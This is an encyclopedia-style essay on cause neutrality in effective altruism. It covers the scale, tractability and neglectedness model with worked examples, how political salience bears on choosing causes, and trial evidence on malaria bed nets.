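# Cause neutrality in effective altruism: choosing problems by expected impact or by political salience

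## What cause neutrality means

Cause neutrality is the principle that people who want to help others should choose among causes by impartial estimates of how much good they would do in each. A cause is a broad problem area that money or work can address, such as malaria or the suffering of wild animals. People's attachment to a cause, its place in the news and its fit with their politics are not in themselves reasons to choose it. The principle is part of effective altruism, a research field and social movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to help others as much as possible, and then act on the answer. According to William MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), seventeen people chose the movement's name in December 2011 for the new Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had founded at Oxford with the philosopher Toby Ord. The movement's members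 now work mainly on global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and the safety of artificial intelligence. According to the Centre's *CEA press kit*, global health and development received more than 60 per cent of the movement's grant money between 2012 and 2023.

The moral starting point is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972). He wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. Singer assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He argued that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. To show how undemanding this seems, he imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes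 is insignificant compared with a child's death.

The principle is more demanding than it looks because it takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help but don't. A Bengali ten thousand miles away has the same claim on our help as a neighbour's child. Singer allowed that nearness can matter in practice because people often judge the needs of those close by better, but he thought relief organisations with observers on the spot had removed most of that advantage. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) credits the pond case with helping to inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement.

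Singer asked whether people in rich countries must give. Effective altruists mostly ask where money or time already set aside for helping does the most good. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes no duty to give any particular amount, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders who answered a 2015 survey did not want one in it. So someone who gives away one per cent of her income can be cause neutral about that one per cent.

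### The dementia example

*Cause neutrality*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, says that people should rank causes by an impartial judgement of the good they would do, without letting "saliency or personal attachment" sway them. It gives the example of a donor whose relative had dementia and who is thinking of funding dementia research. If she values everyone's welfare equally, and dementia research is not the most effective way to help people, she should, if she is neutral, put the money elsewhere.

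Suppose that $1,000 for dementia research does 2 units of good and $1,000 for some other cause does 10. A donor who counts everyone equally funds the other cause. A donor who gives the welfare of people with dementia six times the weight of anyone else's scores the research at 12 and the other cause at 10, so she funds the research. Both donors apply the same method correctly, but they reach different answers because their values differ.

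Most donors in this position are moved by loyalty to a particular person, not by a belief that dementia patients matter six times as much as malaria patients. Theron Pummer argues in *People and charitable causes are importantly different* that this loyalty does not extend to strangers with the same illness. He grants that someone may rescue a drowning fiancé instead of ten drowning strangers. But if the fiancé has died of cancer, a donation to a cancer charity cannot help him. Everyone it might help is a stranger, as with a malaria charity.

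A donor might defend a gift to cancer research as a way to honour a fiancé who died of cancer. Pummer replies that this assumes the donor must honour the fiancé as one of the "people with cancer", when "people who have suffered" would do as well. A malaria donation could then honour the fiancé too, and might save far more people. This seems right for a relative who has died. It is less convincing when the relative is alive and the research might help in time, because the donor's loved one is then a possible beneficiary and the partiality that Pummer accepts applies directly.

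Personal history can also matter for practical reasons. MacAskill and Pummer (2020) point out in *Effective Altruism* that skills and experience vary, so different people can do more good on different problems. A neurologist who nursed her father through dementia may be the right person to work on it if that experience makes her work better. Such experience matters much less for a donor, whose dollar is worth the same as anyone else's and who can rely on an expert's judgement of where to send it.

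### Four meanings of one term

People have used "cause neutrality" for several different things. Stefan Schubert, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017, separated four of them.

| Concept | What it describes | Opposite | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-impartiality | How someone chooses: by impartial estimates of impact | Cause-partiality | Moving a donation from dementia to malaria because the estimates favour malaria |
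| Cause-agnosticism | What someone believes: she is unsure how causes compare | Cause-decidedness | Not knowing whether malaria or farm animals should get the next grant |
| Cause-generality | What an investment can do: it builds capacity that could serve any cause | Cause-specificity | Holding money in reserve, or training staff to reason well |
| Cause-divergence | Where the money goes: to specific work on several causes | Cause-convergence | A foundation with separate malaria, farm animal and pandemic programmes |

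Most people use "cause neutrality" to mean cause-impartiality, which does not entail any of the term's other senses. For example, an impartial donor need not remain uncertain about which cause is best. She should presumably be unsure before she compares them, but if a few causes do vastly more good per dollar than the rest, modest errors in the estimates will not change the order, and she may end up quite certain that malaria comes first.

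A cause-neutral donor may fund only malaria. A few thousand dollars will not use up the good opportunities in a field, so the best cause for her first dollar is normally also the best for her last. A large foundation can spend hundreds of millions of dollars, which can exhaust the best projects in one cause and make a second cause the better use of additional money. Someone who splits her yearly giving among her mother's hospice, a donkey sanctuary and her old school out of affection for all three is diversified but not cause neutral.

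Impartiality does not require general-purpose investments. A donor who is sure which cause is best may do more good by funding that cause than by funding the training of people who could work on anything.

Cause neutrality is easily confused with supporting many causes or keeping resources flexible, because an impartial person who is unsure which cause is best has reasons to do both. A small grant to the second-best cause provides information about it, and flexible money or staff can move if the ranking changes. This confusion leads to bad arguments. When Michelle Hutchinson argued in 2016 that Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, was cause neutral, one reader objected that by her definition many groups working only on global health, or only on animals, would qualify too. Some of them would, and that is not a problem for the definition.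 Whether a single-cause group is neutral depends on how it chose its cause, which its list of grants doesn't show.

### Impartial about what?

Schubert's cause-impartiality contains two ideas. Means-impartiality is impartiality about the means to one's moral ends, whatever those ends are. Moral impartiality is giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Bernard Gert's general definition of impartiality, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps distinguish them. Gert defines a person as impartial in some respect, with regard to some group, if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose from them. Moral impartiality fits this definition directly, with giving help as the respect and everyone whose interests count as the group. Means-impartiality concerns causes and methods, and a person can have it while caring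 about a very small group.

A donor who cares only about her compatriots might compare road safety, cancer screening and suicide prevention without favour, and fund whichever saves the most of them. She is means-impartial but morally partial. The reverse is also possible, at least in theory. Someone could believe that all people count equally but keep giving to a local charity from habit, and few would call that neutral either.

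Means-impartiality alone requires little. MacAskill notes that if effective altruism covered any view of the good at all, white supremacists could count as practising it. He therefore adopts impartial welfarism as a working assumption, meaning that the good is wellbeing and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Cause neutrality follows, so a committed effective altruist switches causes if doing so would do more for wellbeing without breaking a moral constraint. MacAskill excludes views on which compatriots count for more than foreigners, but he leaves open how to weigh the wellbeing of different creatures. Two donors who follow the same steps can therefore choose different causes if one gives an animal's pain substantial weight and the other gives it almost none.

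Cause neutrality also leaves open how to add up benefits. In MacAskill and Pummer's example of a simple additive view, preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000, so sparing 200,001 people a headache (2,000.01 units) does more good than saving two lives (2,000 units). Many people reject that result, and a donor who rejects it may rank causes differently. MacAskill and Pummer also allow that the best work on poverty, on animals and on the far future may not be comparable, in which case a neutral donor could be left with several options, none better than the others.

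Neutral donors also differ in how they treat risk. Expected value is the sum of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. In an example from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles*, a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is worth 10 lives in expectation, and so is better than saving 5 for certain. A risk-averse donor may still choose to save the 5. Others accept side-constraints, such as rights that they may not violate even to do more good overall. The definition of cause impartiality in *Utilitarianism and Practical Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, refers only to the expected amount of good. Schubert's definition covers all three rules, and it better fits a movement with many members who are not utilitarians. Neutrality does rule out changing the rule to suit the cause, for example by demanding certainty from malaria charities while accepting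 long odds from dementia research.

Schubert doubts that real people can be fully cause-impartial, given their biases and the amount of information involved, and treats it as an ideal. He distinguishes attempted impartiality, the use of methods meant to help people compare causes fairly, from actual impartiality. Attempts can fail because people can fill in a scoring framework so that their favourite cause wins, or because a measurement technique unintentionally favours causes whose results are easy to count. For MacAskill and Pummer, sincerely trying is enough for someone to be engaged in effective altruism. That is a reasonable standard for membership, but it gives readers little reason to trust a person's ranking of causes. They would also want to know what evidence would have changed the ranking.

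### Four ways political salience might matter

Political salience is how prominent a problem is in public debate, news and party conflict at a given time. Political fit is how well a cause matches the ideology or party loyalties of the person choosing it. Both can change quickly. In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development, President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax and the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Within days AI safety had become more salient and, for a loyal supporter of the president, a worse political fit, but neither change affected the size of the risk.

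A neutral donor does not give a cause credit merely for being prominent. But prominence could still bear on her choice, in four ways.

News coverage might be a sign that a problem is large. Singer chose Bengal as his example partly because the size of the emergency had brought it publicity. He also observed that in many parts of the world people die of malnutrition without any special emergency, and these steady deaths seldom lead the news. Coverage is therefore a rough clue for a donor who has no better information, but it adds little once she has decent figures for deaths and illness.

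Prominence might count against a cause because it can be a sign of crowding. If everyone is talking about a problem, other people are probably paying for work on it already, and the next dollar may do less. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that important problems are often crowded, while highly neglected ones are often hard to make progress on. But a prominent problem can still be underfunded. By Singer's figures, Bengal had received about £65 million from all sources, 14 per cent of the estimated £464 million needed to keep the refugees alive for a year, though no government could claim to be unaware of the emergency. Donors should therefore check a cause's funding rather than infer it from prominence.

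Salience might also affect how much a donation achieves. Legislators find time for subjects that voters are asking about, and a campaign that would have failed last year may succeed while the public is watching. But attention can also harden the opposition, as the quarrel over AI in Washington suggests, and once a cause is identified with one party, the other has a motive to block it. So a neutral donor has to estimate whether salience helps or hurts work on a particular problem at a particular time.

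A cause-neutral donor can consider how political salience affects a problem's size, crowding and ease of progress, because these are the three quantities in the movement's standard formula for comparing causes. She gives up her neutrality if she treats salience as a source of duty. Some people hold that a citizen owes something to those her own government is currently wronging, even if her money would save more lives abroad. Promises can also create such duties. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tossing a coin to settle a choice would be impartial, but many would say it is the wrong sort of impartiality because it ignores what the chooser has already promised.

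The neutral donor could deny that such civic duties exist. If she accepts them, she could treat them as side-constraints, fulfilling them first and distributing the rest by impact. She could also give her fellow citizens extra weight in her estimates, but she would then give up her moral impartiality. In any case, salience seems to matter less here than it first appears to. The duty, if it is real, presumably comes from the wrong and from her connection to the government that commits it, not from the news coverage through which she learns of it. An equally grave wrong by the same government that no newspaper had reported would create just as strong a duty once she knew about it.

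A cause-neutral donor can still fund political work. MacAskill pairs cause-neutrality with means-neutrality, meaning openness to any method that violates no side-constraint, and concludes that if systemic change would do the most good in expectation, it is the best thing to work on. His examples include grants to groups that work on migration from poor countries to rich ones, the promotion of alternative voting systems, and lobbying that got large retailers and fast-food chains to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. Singer wrote in 1972 that he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning more important than giving, though he doubted that preaching without practising would achieve much. A neutral donor can also conclude that campaigning is more important, but only after comparing the two. She also cannot rank political work last because the results of a vaccine trial are easier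 to interpret than those of an election.

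## The model: scale, tractability and neglectedness

A neutral donor needs a common unit to compare a vaccine trial with an election campaign. Effective altruists use marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good that the next dollar or hour would do, rather than the average over all spending so far. Nobody has measured this for most problems, so effective altruists split it into three quantities that are easier to estimate. Scale is the good that solving a problem, or a fixed share of it, would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem.

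The standard version of the model comes from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours adopted the framework from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and refined it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

### How the formula works

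Each quantity is a ratio:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar. The formula holds whatever the relation between money and progress, because it only splits one ratio into three.

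Neglectedness is one divided by current spending. For example, adding a dollar to a budget of $1 million increases it by one millionth. If G is the good done, s the share of the problem solved and R the resources, the formula in calculus notation is dG/dR = (dG/ds) × (R × ds/dR) × (1/R).

The case for neglected problems depends on a further assumption, since tractability might be low wherever spending is low. The assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. If s is the share solved and R is the resources spent, then s = a + k ln R, where a and k are constants. Tractability is then k at every level of spending, and the good done by the next dollar is S × k ÷ R, where S is the scale. If two problems have the same scale and tractability but one has ten times the funding, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good there.

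In a hypothetical example, two diseases each cause the loss of 50 million healthy life-years a year. Governments and charities spend $10 billion a year on the crowded disease and $100 million on the neglected one. Doubling the spending on either would prevent 10 per cent of the loss, or 5 million life-years. That works out at $2,000 per life-year for the crowded disease and $20 for the neglected one. The next dollar spent does better than the average over the doubling, at about $1,390 and $14 per life-year, but in both cases a dollar saves 100 times as many life-years when spent on the neglected disease.

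The gap between the two diseases closes only slowly as funding for the neglected one grows. A donor with $9.9 billion a year could raise spending on the neglected disease to the level of the crowded one. That would be about 6.6 doublings and would save about 33 million life-years a year. The same money would not quite double spending on the crowded disease and would save about 5 million.

The two diseases are equally cost-effective if doubling spending solves only 0.1 per cent of the neglected one, because $100 million then buys 50,000 life-years, again at $2,000 each. Kwa (2023), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that calling one cause 100 times less tractable than another is a strong claim. It implies that the other cause is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the hard one.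 The arithmetic supports him, since at 0.1 per cent per doubling, even a thousandfold increase in spending (about ten doublings) would solve only 1 per cent of the disease.

80,000 Hours turns the factors into scores, with two points for each tenfold increase, so that people can add them instead of multiplying. The neglected disease leads by 4 points, the smallest gap at which 80,000 Hours has a "reasonable level of confidence" in its ranking. The scores sometimes differ so much that one problem would be 10,000 times better to work on than another. The organisation doesn't believe the real differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

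### Drawing the boundaries

The result depends on how people define the problem and what they count as spending on it. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could make a cause look better by redefining it.

Much useful work is also indirect. Few institutes try to prevent ageing, but a great deal of biomedical research bears on it. 80,000 Hours counts only direct spending and adjusts its tractability score to account for the rest. Suppose the neglected disease gets $100 million directly and another $900 million through research on related illnesses. Doubling the direct money raises the total by only a tenth, so it solves about 1.4 per cent of the problem instead of 10 per cent. The next dollar is then 10 times better than a dollar for the crowded disease,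 not 100 times better as it would seem without the correction.

The opposite error is to count neglect twice. In everyday speech, a "tractable" problem is one where an extra dollar does a lot of good, partly because little has been spent on it already. Someone who rated the neglected disease 100 times more tractable for that reason, and then multiplied by 100 for neglect, would rate it 10,000 times better. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative solvability score with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, as it announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. That definition avoids the double count as long as scorers stick to it.

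### Why returns might be logarithmic

The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes the theoretical case for assuming logarithmic returns in *The law of logarithmic returns*. Suppose a field contains thirty problems of equal value. Ten cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. If people solve the cheapest problems first, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

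Cotton-Barratt argues that returns to effort are roughly logarithmic if difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, easy problems are not systematically more or less valuable than hard ones, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. The result also holds approximately if people know nothing about difficulty and spread their effort evenly. In one model of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under exact logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9.

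The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has stayed roughly constant while spending on drug development has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns predict, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that this pattern may have other causes. He calls the rule a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and expects it to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. If both diseases lay on the same square-root curve, a hundredfold difference in spending would make the next dollar 10 times as effective on the less-funded disease, rather than the 100 times that logarithmic returns predict.

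The right measure of spending also depends on the problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, malaria nets last only about two years, so the relevant figure is spending within that period. A vaccine has to be invented only once, so the relevant figure is everything ever spent on the research. A vaccine project with a small budget this year may be crowded if it had large budgets for the previous thirty years.

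### From public attention to low impact

80,000 Hours uses the model to argue that the problems people tend to come across, which everyone is already talking about, are "probably not the highest-impact ones" because of diminishing returns. It contrasts cancer with parasitic worms, which infect about a billion people, most of them poor, and are far easier to treat. It also cites "Baby Jessica", a girl who fell into a Texas well in 1987. Donors gave more than $700,000 after heavy news coverage, while the many children who die of malaria each day attract little notice.

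This advice is useful to a donor who hears about the crowded disease every week and has never heard of the other one. But concluding that a much-discussed problem is a poorer choice requires five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the two diseases | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Talk brings money | The disease in the news is the one with $10 billion | The Bengal refugees of 1971 were famous and had 14 per cent of the money they needed |
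| The money works on the problem | The $10 billion pays for treatment that helps | Most of it goes to projects that achieve nothing |
| Returns diminish at the present level of spending | Each further doubling solves no more than the last | A project pays off only when complete, or a movement needs a critical mass |
| Other funders' choices don't reflect impact | They overlooked the neglected disease for some unrelated reason | They looked at it and found that it was very hard to treat |
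| Attention doesn't make progress easier | Doubling solves 10 per cent of either | A law can pass only while the public is watching |

A donor can check whether public discussion of a problem has brought it money by estimating the resources that go to it. 80,000 Hours calls this estimate the most objective measure of neglectedness.

It is harder to find out whether the money works. Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders to see prison life, spread to more than 30 states and inspired an award-winning documentary and a hit television series. Reviews of the trials concluded that it probably increased crime. When much of a problem's budget goes to programmes that don't work, the problem is less crowded than its total spending suggests. If only $100 million of the $10 billion spent on the crowded disease bought treatment that worked, the next well-spent dollar might do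 as much good there as it would for the neglected disease.

### Estimating the next dollar directly

John Halstead, an effective altruist researcher, objected that the movement relies far too much on the three factors. If the terms cancel, anyone who can fill in all of them already knows how much good the next dollar will do. Someone who knows that another $100 million would save 5 million life-years can divide one by the other, and gains nothing by working through the three factors first. In his view, neglectedness is just one of several influences on how much of a problem a dollar will solve, along with others such as political opposition and the amount of coordination needed.

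Direct estimates also need fewer inputs. Suppose a clinic can cure a patient for $50, and each cure adds half a healthy life-year. A healthy life-year then costs $100, and a donor can work this out without knowing the total burden of the disease or assuming diminishing returns.

*How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a doctoral thesis chapter posted in response to Halstead, defends using all three factors when returns diminish. The value of the next dollar then depends on the height of the returns curve (scale), its shape (tractability) and how far along it current spending has reached (neglectedness). If returns were constant, scale and the cost of solving a given share of the problem would be enough. A direct estimate must also account for other people's spending, because the clinic's $50 does nothing extra if a government would have paid for the cure anyway.

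The thesis chapter also argues that nobody can rate a promising problem without some solution in mind. Saying that poverty is a higher priority than climate change is shorthand for saying that the best ways we know to reduce poverty do more good per dollar than the best ways we know to limit climate change. Single factors are useful mainly for rejecting a problem early because it is tiny, nothing will solve it, or others will solve it regardless. This seems right, and it means that one new treatment can change a cause's ranking.

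80,000 Hours accepts direct estimates where the data exist, as they often do in health economics. It built the three-factor method for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody has tested a solution. But tractability, which it describes as typically the hardest factor to score, is least certain in those areas. A donor who refuses to guess will favour causes with countable results, which is one of the failures of attempted impartiality that Schubert described. Any guesses also have to be combined carefully.

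### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Averaging logarithmic scores can rank causes wrongly even when the underlying estimates are reasonable. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, considers a quantity with a 10 per cent chance of being 1 billion and a 90 per cent chance of being 1 million. Its expected value is about 101 million. A scorer who converts each possibility to a logarithm and then averages gets the equivalent of about 2 million, which is 50 times too low, or an error of 3.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. This underrates causes with a small chance of a very large result. Scorers can avoid the error by taking the average before the logarithm.

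The factors can also be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong expected gain. Suppose the neglected disease is equally likely to have either of two forms. In one, it causes the loss of 99 million life-years, and doubling the spending solves 1 per cent of the problem. In the other, it causes the loss of 1 million, and doubling the spending solves 19 per cent. The averages are 50 million and 10 per cent, as before, and multiplying them gives 5 million life-years. But the expected gain is only 590,000, because the disease is hard to treat in the case where it is large. The neglected disease is then about 12 times better than the crowded one.

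If scale and tractability rise together, multiplying their averages gives too low a figure instead. St Jules suggests that the correlation could be positive or negative for wild animal suffering. If more kinds of animal can suffer, the problem is larger, and progress might be harder, or easier if there turn out to be cheap ways to help invertebrates. The possible error has no upper limit and grows with the uncertainty.

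Logarithmic scores also can't represent harm, because negative numbers have no logarithm. If a project like Scared Straight makes things worse, its tractability is below zero, and the 80,000 Hours rubric has no score for it. Someone choosing scores from 0 to 8 may not think to ask whether a project could do harm.

### Why other people neglect a problem

Diminishing returns alone do not make neglected problems better choices. Suppose every other funder is well informed, counts everyone equally and sends each dollar where it will do the most good. If the next dollar does more good for one disease than for another, funders move money to the first until the next dollar does equal good for both. In the logarithmic model the next dollar's value is S × k ÷ R, so funders stop moving money when spending on each problem is proportional to S × k. Every problem still has diminishing returns, but the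 next dollar does the same good in every funded problem, so a new donor cannot use budget size to choose between them. Problems with no funding are worse choices, because even the first dollar there does less good than a dollar elsewhere.

The tie in the two-disease example is such an equilibrium. If doubling its funding solves 0.1 per cent of one disease and 10 per cent of the other, sensible funders will give the second 100 times as much money.

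Most funders' choices are neither perfectly informed nor random, so a small budget is weak evidence that a problem is hard and may justify only a modest discount to its expected impact. Suppose a donor thinks that doubling spending on the neglected disease would solve 10 per cent of the problem, but sees a 50 per cent chance that other funders stayed away because they know the true figure is 0.1 per cent. Her expected figure is about 5 per cent, which still makes the neglected disease about 50 times better than the crowded one. A hundredfold gap would disappear only if she were nearly certain of the lower figure, or saw a real chance of doing harm.

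80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem "for bad reasons". One important bad reason, in its view, is that other people place too little value on those the problem affects, such as future generations. Suppose other funders give some group a hundredth of the weight they give everyone else, and otherwise fund sensibly. In the model, they will spend a hundredth of what they would spend on that group if they weighted it equally. The next dollar for the group will then do 100 times as much good as a dollar spent on others, if everyone's interests count equally. Cause neutrality and neglectedness support each other here, since an impartial donor should expect to find the best opportunities where other people are partial.

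If funding follows the news, problems that get little coverage are short of money for a reason unrelated to impact. But if reporters and voters respond partly to the size of a problem, some of the funding gap is justified. Low salience is therefore a good reason to investigate a problem, and funding decisions should then rest on what the investigation finds.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which discusses how researchers should choose safety problems, warns that people overweight neglectedness because it is often the easiest factor to estimate, and that they dismiss a problem once they learn others are interested in it. It recommends judging problems by the product of scale, tractability and neglectedness. A problem that receives 100 times as much money as another is still twice as good a choice if it is 200 times as large and equally tractable.

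The paper also points out that the framework applies to decisions at the margin and is a poor guide for whole research communities or grantmakers. If everyone in a field left its popular problems, those problems would become neglected. 80,000 Hours advises large groups to work out the ideal spread of people across problems and move towards it. Effective altruism is now big enough for this to matter. The EA Forum post *a public choice take on effective altruism* observes that as the movement grows, the causes it champions become less neglected, while its organisations and careers still depend on them.

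### Projects that pay off only when complete

For some problems, partial progress is worth almost nothing, as when a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. The scale ratio, which is the good done per share of the problem solved, is then close to zero until the last share, so a donor who looks only at the next step will never fund such a problem.

Suppose a vaccine would save 50 million life-years and is certain to cost $1 billion. On average, each dollar buys 0.05 life-years. If funders have spent $900 million and then run out of money, the last $100 million produces the whole benefit, at 0.5 life-years per dollar. The project was a worse choice when nobody had funded it, because a small donor's money would probably have been wasted. In this case, the project is a better choice when it is less neglected, until someone else has promised the remaining money.

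This advantage shrinks when nobody knows the total cost. Suppose the vaccine might need anything between $100 million and about $100 billion, a range of ten doublings, and is equally likely to succeed in each. Every doubling of spending then has a 10 per cent chance of producing the vaccine. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as solving 10 per cent of it for certain, so expected returns are again logarithmic. The model of diminishing returns therefore suits research of unknown difficulty but fits large projects with a known price poorly. In early 2020, $2 million was clearly too little to develop a Covid vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, so doubling that sum would have been worth far less than doubling $100 billion.

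### When joining a crowd is best

Some effective altruists argued in 2025 that popular movements are a general exception to diminishing returns. In their view, each new protester makes a march harder to ignore and draws in others, so new support for a well-known cause makes its existing support more valuable. Donny Feng explains on the EA Forum that returns tend to diminish when interventions are modular, additive and independent, because these features generally prevent spillovers. Returns can increase when an intervention becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, as the internet and social norms do.

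Increasing returns are easy to confuse with compound growth. If every member of a movement recruits one more person, the movement doubles, but returns increase with size only if the thousandth recruit takes fewer resources to recruit than the hundredth, or achieves more after joining.

Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019) applies the argument to political and economic institutions, which may resist pressure until it reaches a critical mass. Broi imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who can each fund a reform or a simpler project with diminishing returns, and assigns numbers to the total good their choices produce.

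| | Bob funds the reform | Bob funds the simple project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the reform | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice funds the simple project | 0.6 | 1 |

If both choose the simple project, they achieve half of what they could have done together. Broi worries that effective altruists won't consider the reform at all, because they habitually take the easiest gains first without asking what a larger sum could achieve. But if Alice does consider it, she needn't be confident that Bob will fund it too. She does more good in expectation by funding the reform if she thinks there is more than a 2 in 9 chance that he will. She can also ask him whether he plans to.

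Broi accepts that the case is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold lies. A law either passes or fails, so some last dollar makes the difference, but a donor can't tell whether it will be hers. Her donation slightly raises the probability of success, by an amount that may shrink as spending grows. Broi gives no established example of a political cause with increasing returns, and claims only that the movement's methods might miss one.

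A threshold curve shows how much one more supporter adds to a campaign at each level of support. Suppose a campaign would bring 1 million healthy life-years if enough people took part. The best estimate of the number needed is 100,000, with even odds that the true figure lies between 89,000 and 111,000. The chance of success with n supporters follows an S-shaped curve: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(n − 100,000)/10,000)). The value of one more supporter is the slope of the curve at n, times the million life-years.

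| Supporters already active | Chance of success | Chance that one more decides it | Expected life-years from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0.7 |
| 80,000 | 12% | 1 in 95,000 | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |
| 120,000 | 88% | 1 in 95,000 | 10.5 |
| 150,000 | 99.3% | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0.7 |

Suppose the same person could save 5 life-years by working on a neglected problem. She should join the campaign if it has between about 71,000 and 129,000 supporters, and otherwise work on the neglected problem. Returns increase up to 100,000 supporters and diminish after that, so neither "avoid crowds" nor "join them" is right over the whole range. The philosopher Christopher Freiman (2025) argues in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that an extra helper is wasted on a collective project that has too few people or more than enough. His argument describes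 the top and bottom rows of the table well but doesn't cover the middle.

Coordination widens the range of support levels at which joining the campaign does more good than working on the neglected problem. At 60,000 supporters, a single recruit adds fewer than 2 life-years. If 40,000 people joined together, they would raise the chance of success from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent, adding 12 life-years each, which is more than they would add by working on the neglected problem.

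Uncertainty about the threshold narrows the range of cases in which joining a popular movement does more good than working on the neglected problem. If the estimate of the threshold were five times less precise, the curve would be flatter and one more supporter would add at most 5 life-years, even at the ideal moment, so joining would never be the better choice. The case for joining therefore depends on people knowing roughly how much support the movement needs. They can learn this from a vote count in a legislature, but not from the number of people talking about a cause, which measures only the size of the crowd. The case also depends on real campaigns behaving like the curve, which has to be tested with evidence about votes and laws.

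## Malaria: trials and cost per life saved

Donors can estimate the effect of their next dollar more directly for malaria than for any other cause. Researchers have tested the main ways of preventing the disease in randomised trials, several of which measured deaths. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, publishes its calculations down to the price of a mosquito net.

The World Health Organization estimates that malaria caused 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025, including the deaths of 464,000 children under five (*Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows*, 2026). Governments and donors provided $3.55 billion to fight the disease, 38 per cent of what WHO thinks necessary. *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says* (Santhosh, 2026) reports that this was no more than in 2015 and almost $6 billion short.

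The malaria death toll is uncertain. Euronews (2025) reported WHO's first estimate for 2024 as 610,000 deaths. WHO now puts the 2025 toll at about 634,000, which it says is about 6,000 more than in 2024, so it must have raised its 2024 estimate to about 628,000. That revision of about 18,000 deaths is three times the increase from 2024 to 2025.

Malaria has a budget of $3.55 billion, so it is less neglected than most of effective altruism's causes. The case for additional funding depends on how much it costs to prevent another death.

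### What the trials found

The strongest evidence concerns insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets both block and kill mosquitoes, so they can protect neighbours who have none. Many researchers therefore randomised whole villages instead of individual children. An earlier version of the main review covered 14 such trials and 8 that randomised individuals, according to the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Do insecticide-treated bed nets reduce deaths in children?* (2004). Even village trials may understate the effect, because the benefit can spread beyond the villages that receive nets. *The fabric of life*, a history of net research, describes this happening in western Kenya.

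Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) updated that review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical trials, and it now includes 23 trials. Five of them, with 200,833 participants, compared treated nets with no nets and counted child deaths from every cause. Deaths were 17 per cent lower with nets (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 23 per cent). *Essential interventions for child health* puts the absolute effect at about 5.5 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected. The evidence that treated nets prevent more deaths than untreated ones is much weaker. It comes from two trials, and the confidence interval runs from 64 per cent fewer deaths to 23 per cent more.

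Counting all deaths avoids having to diagnose each one, which is hard where few children die in hospital. But GiveWell needs the effect on malaria deaths, because malaria's share of child deaths varies from place to place. It estimates that nets cut malaria deaths among under-fives by 68 per cent when coverage is complete and the nets are in good condition. This is consistent with a 17 per cent fall in all child deaths if malaria accounted for a quarter of child deaths in the trial areas, since 68 per cent of a quarter is 17 per cent.

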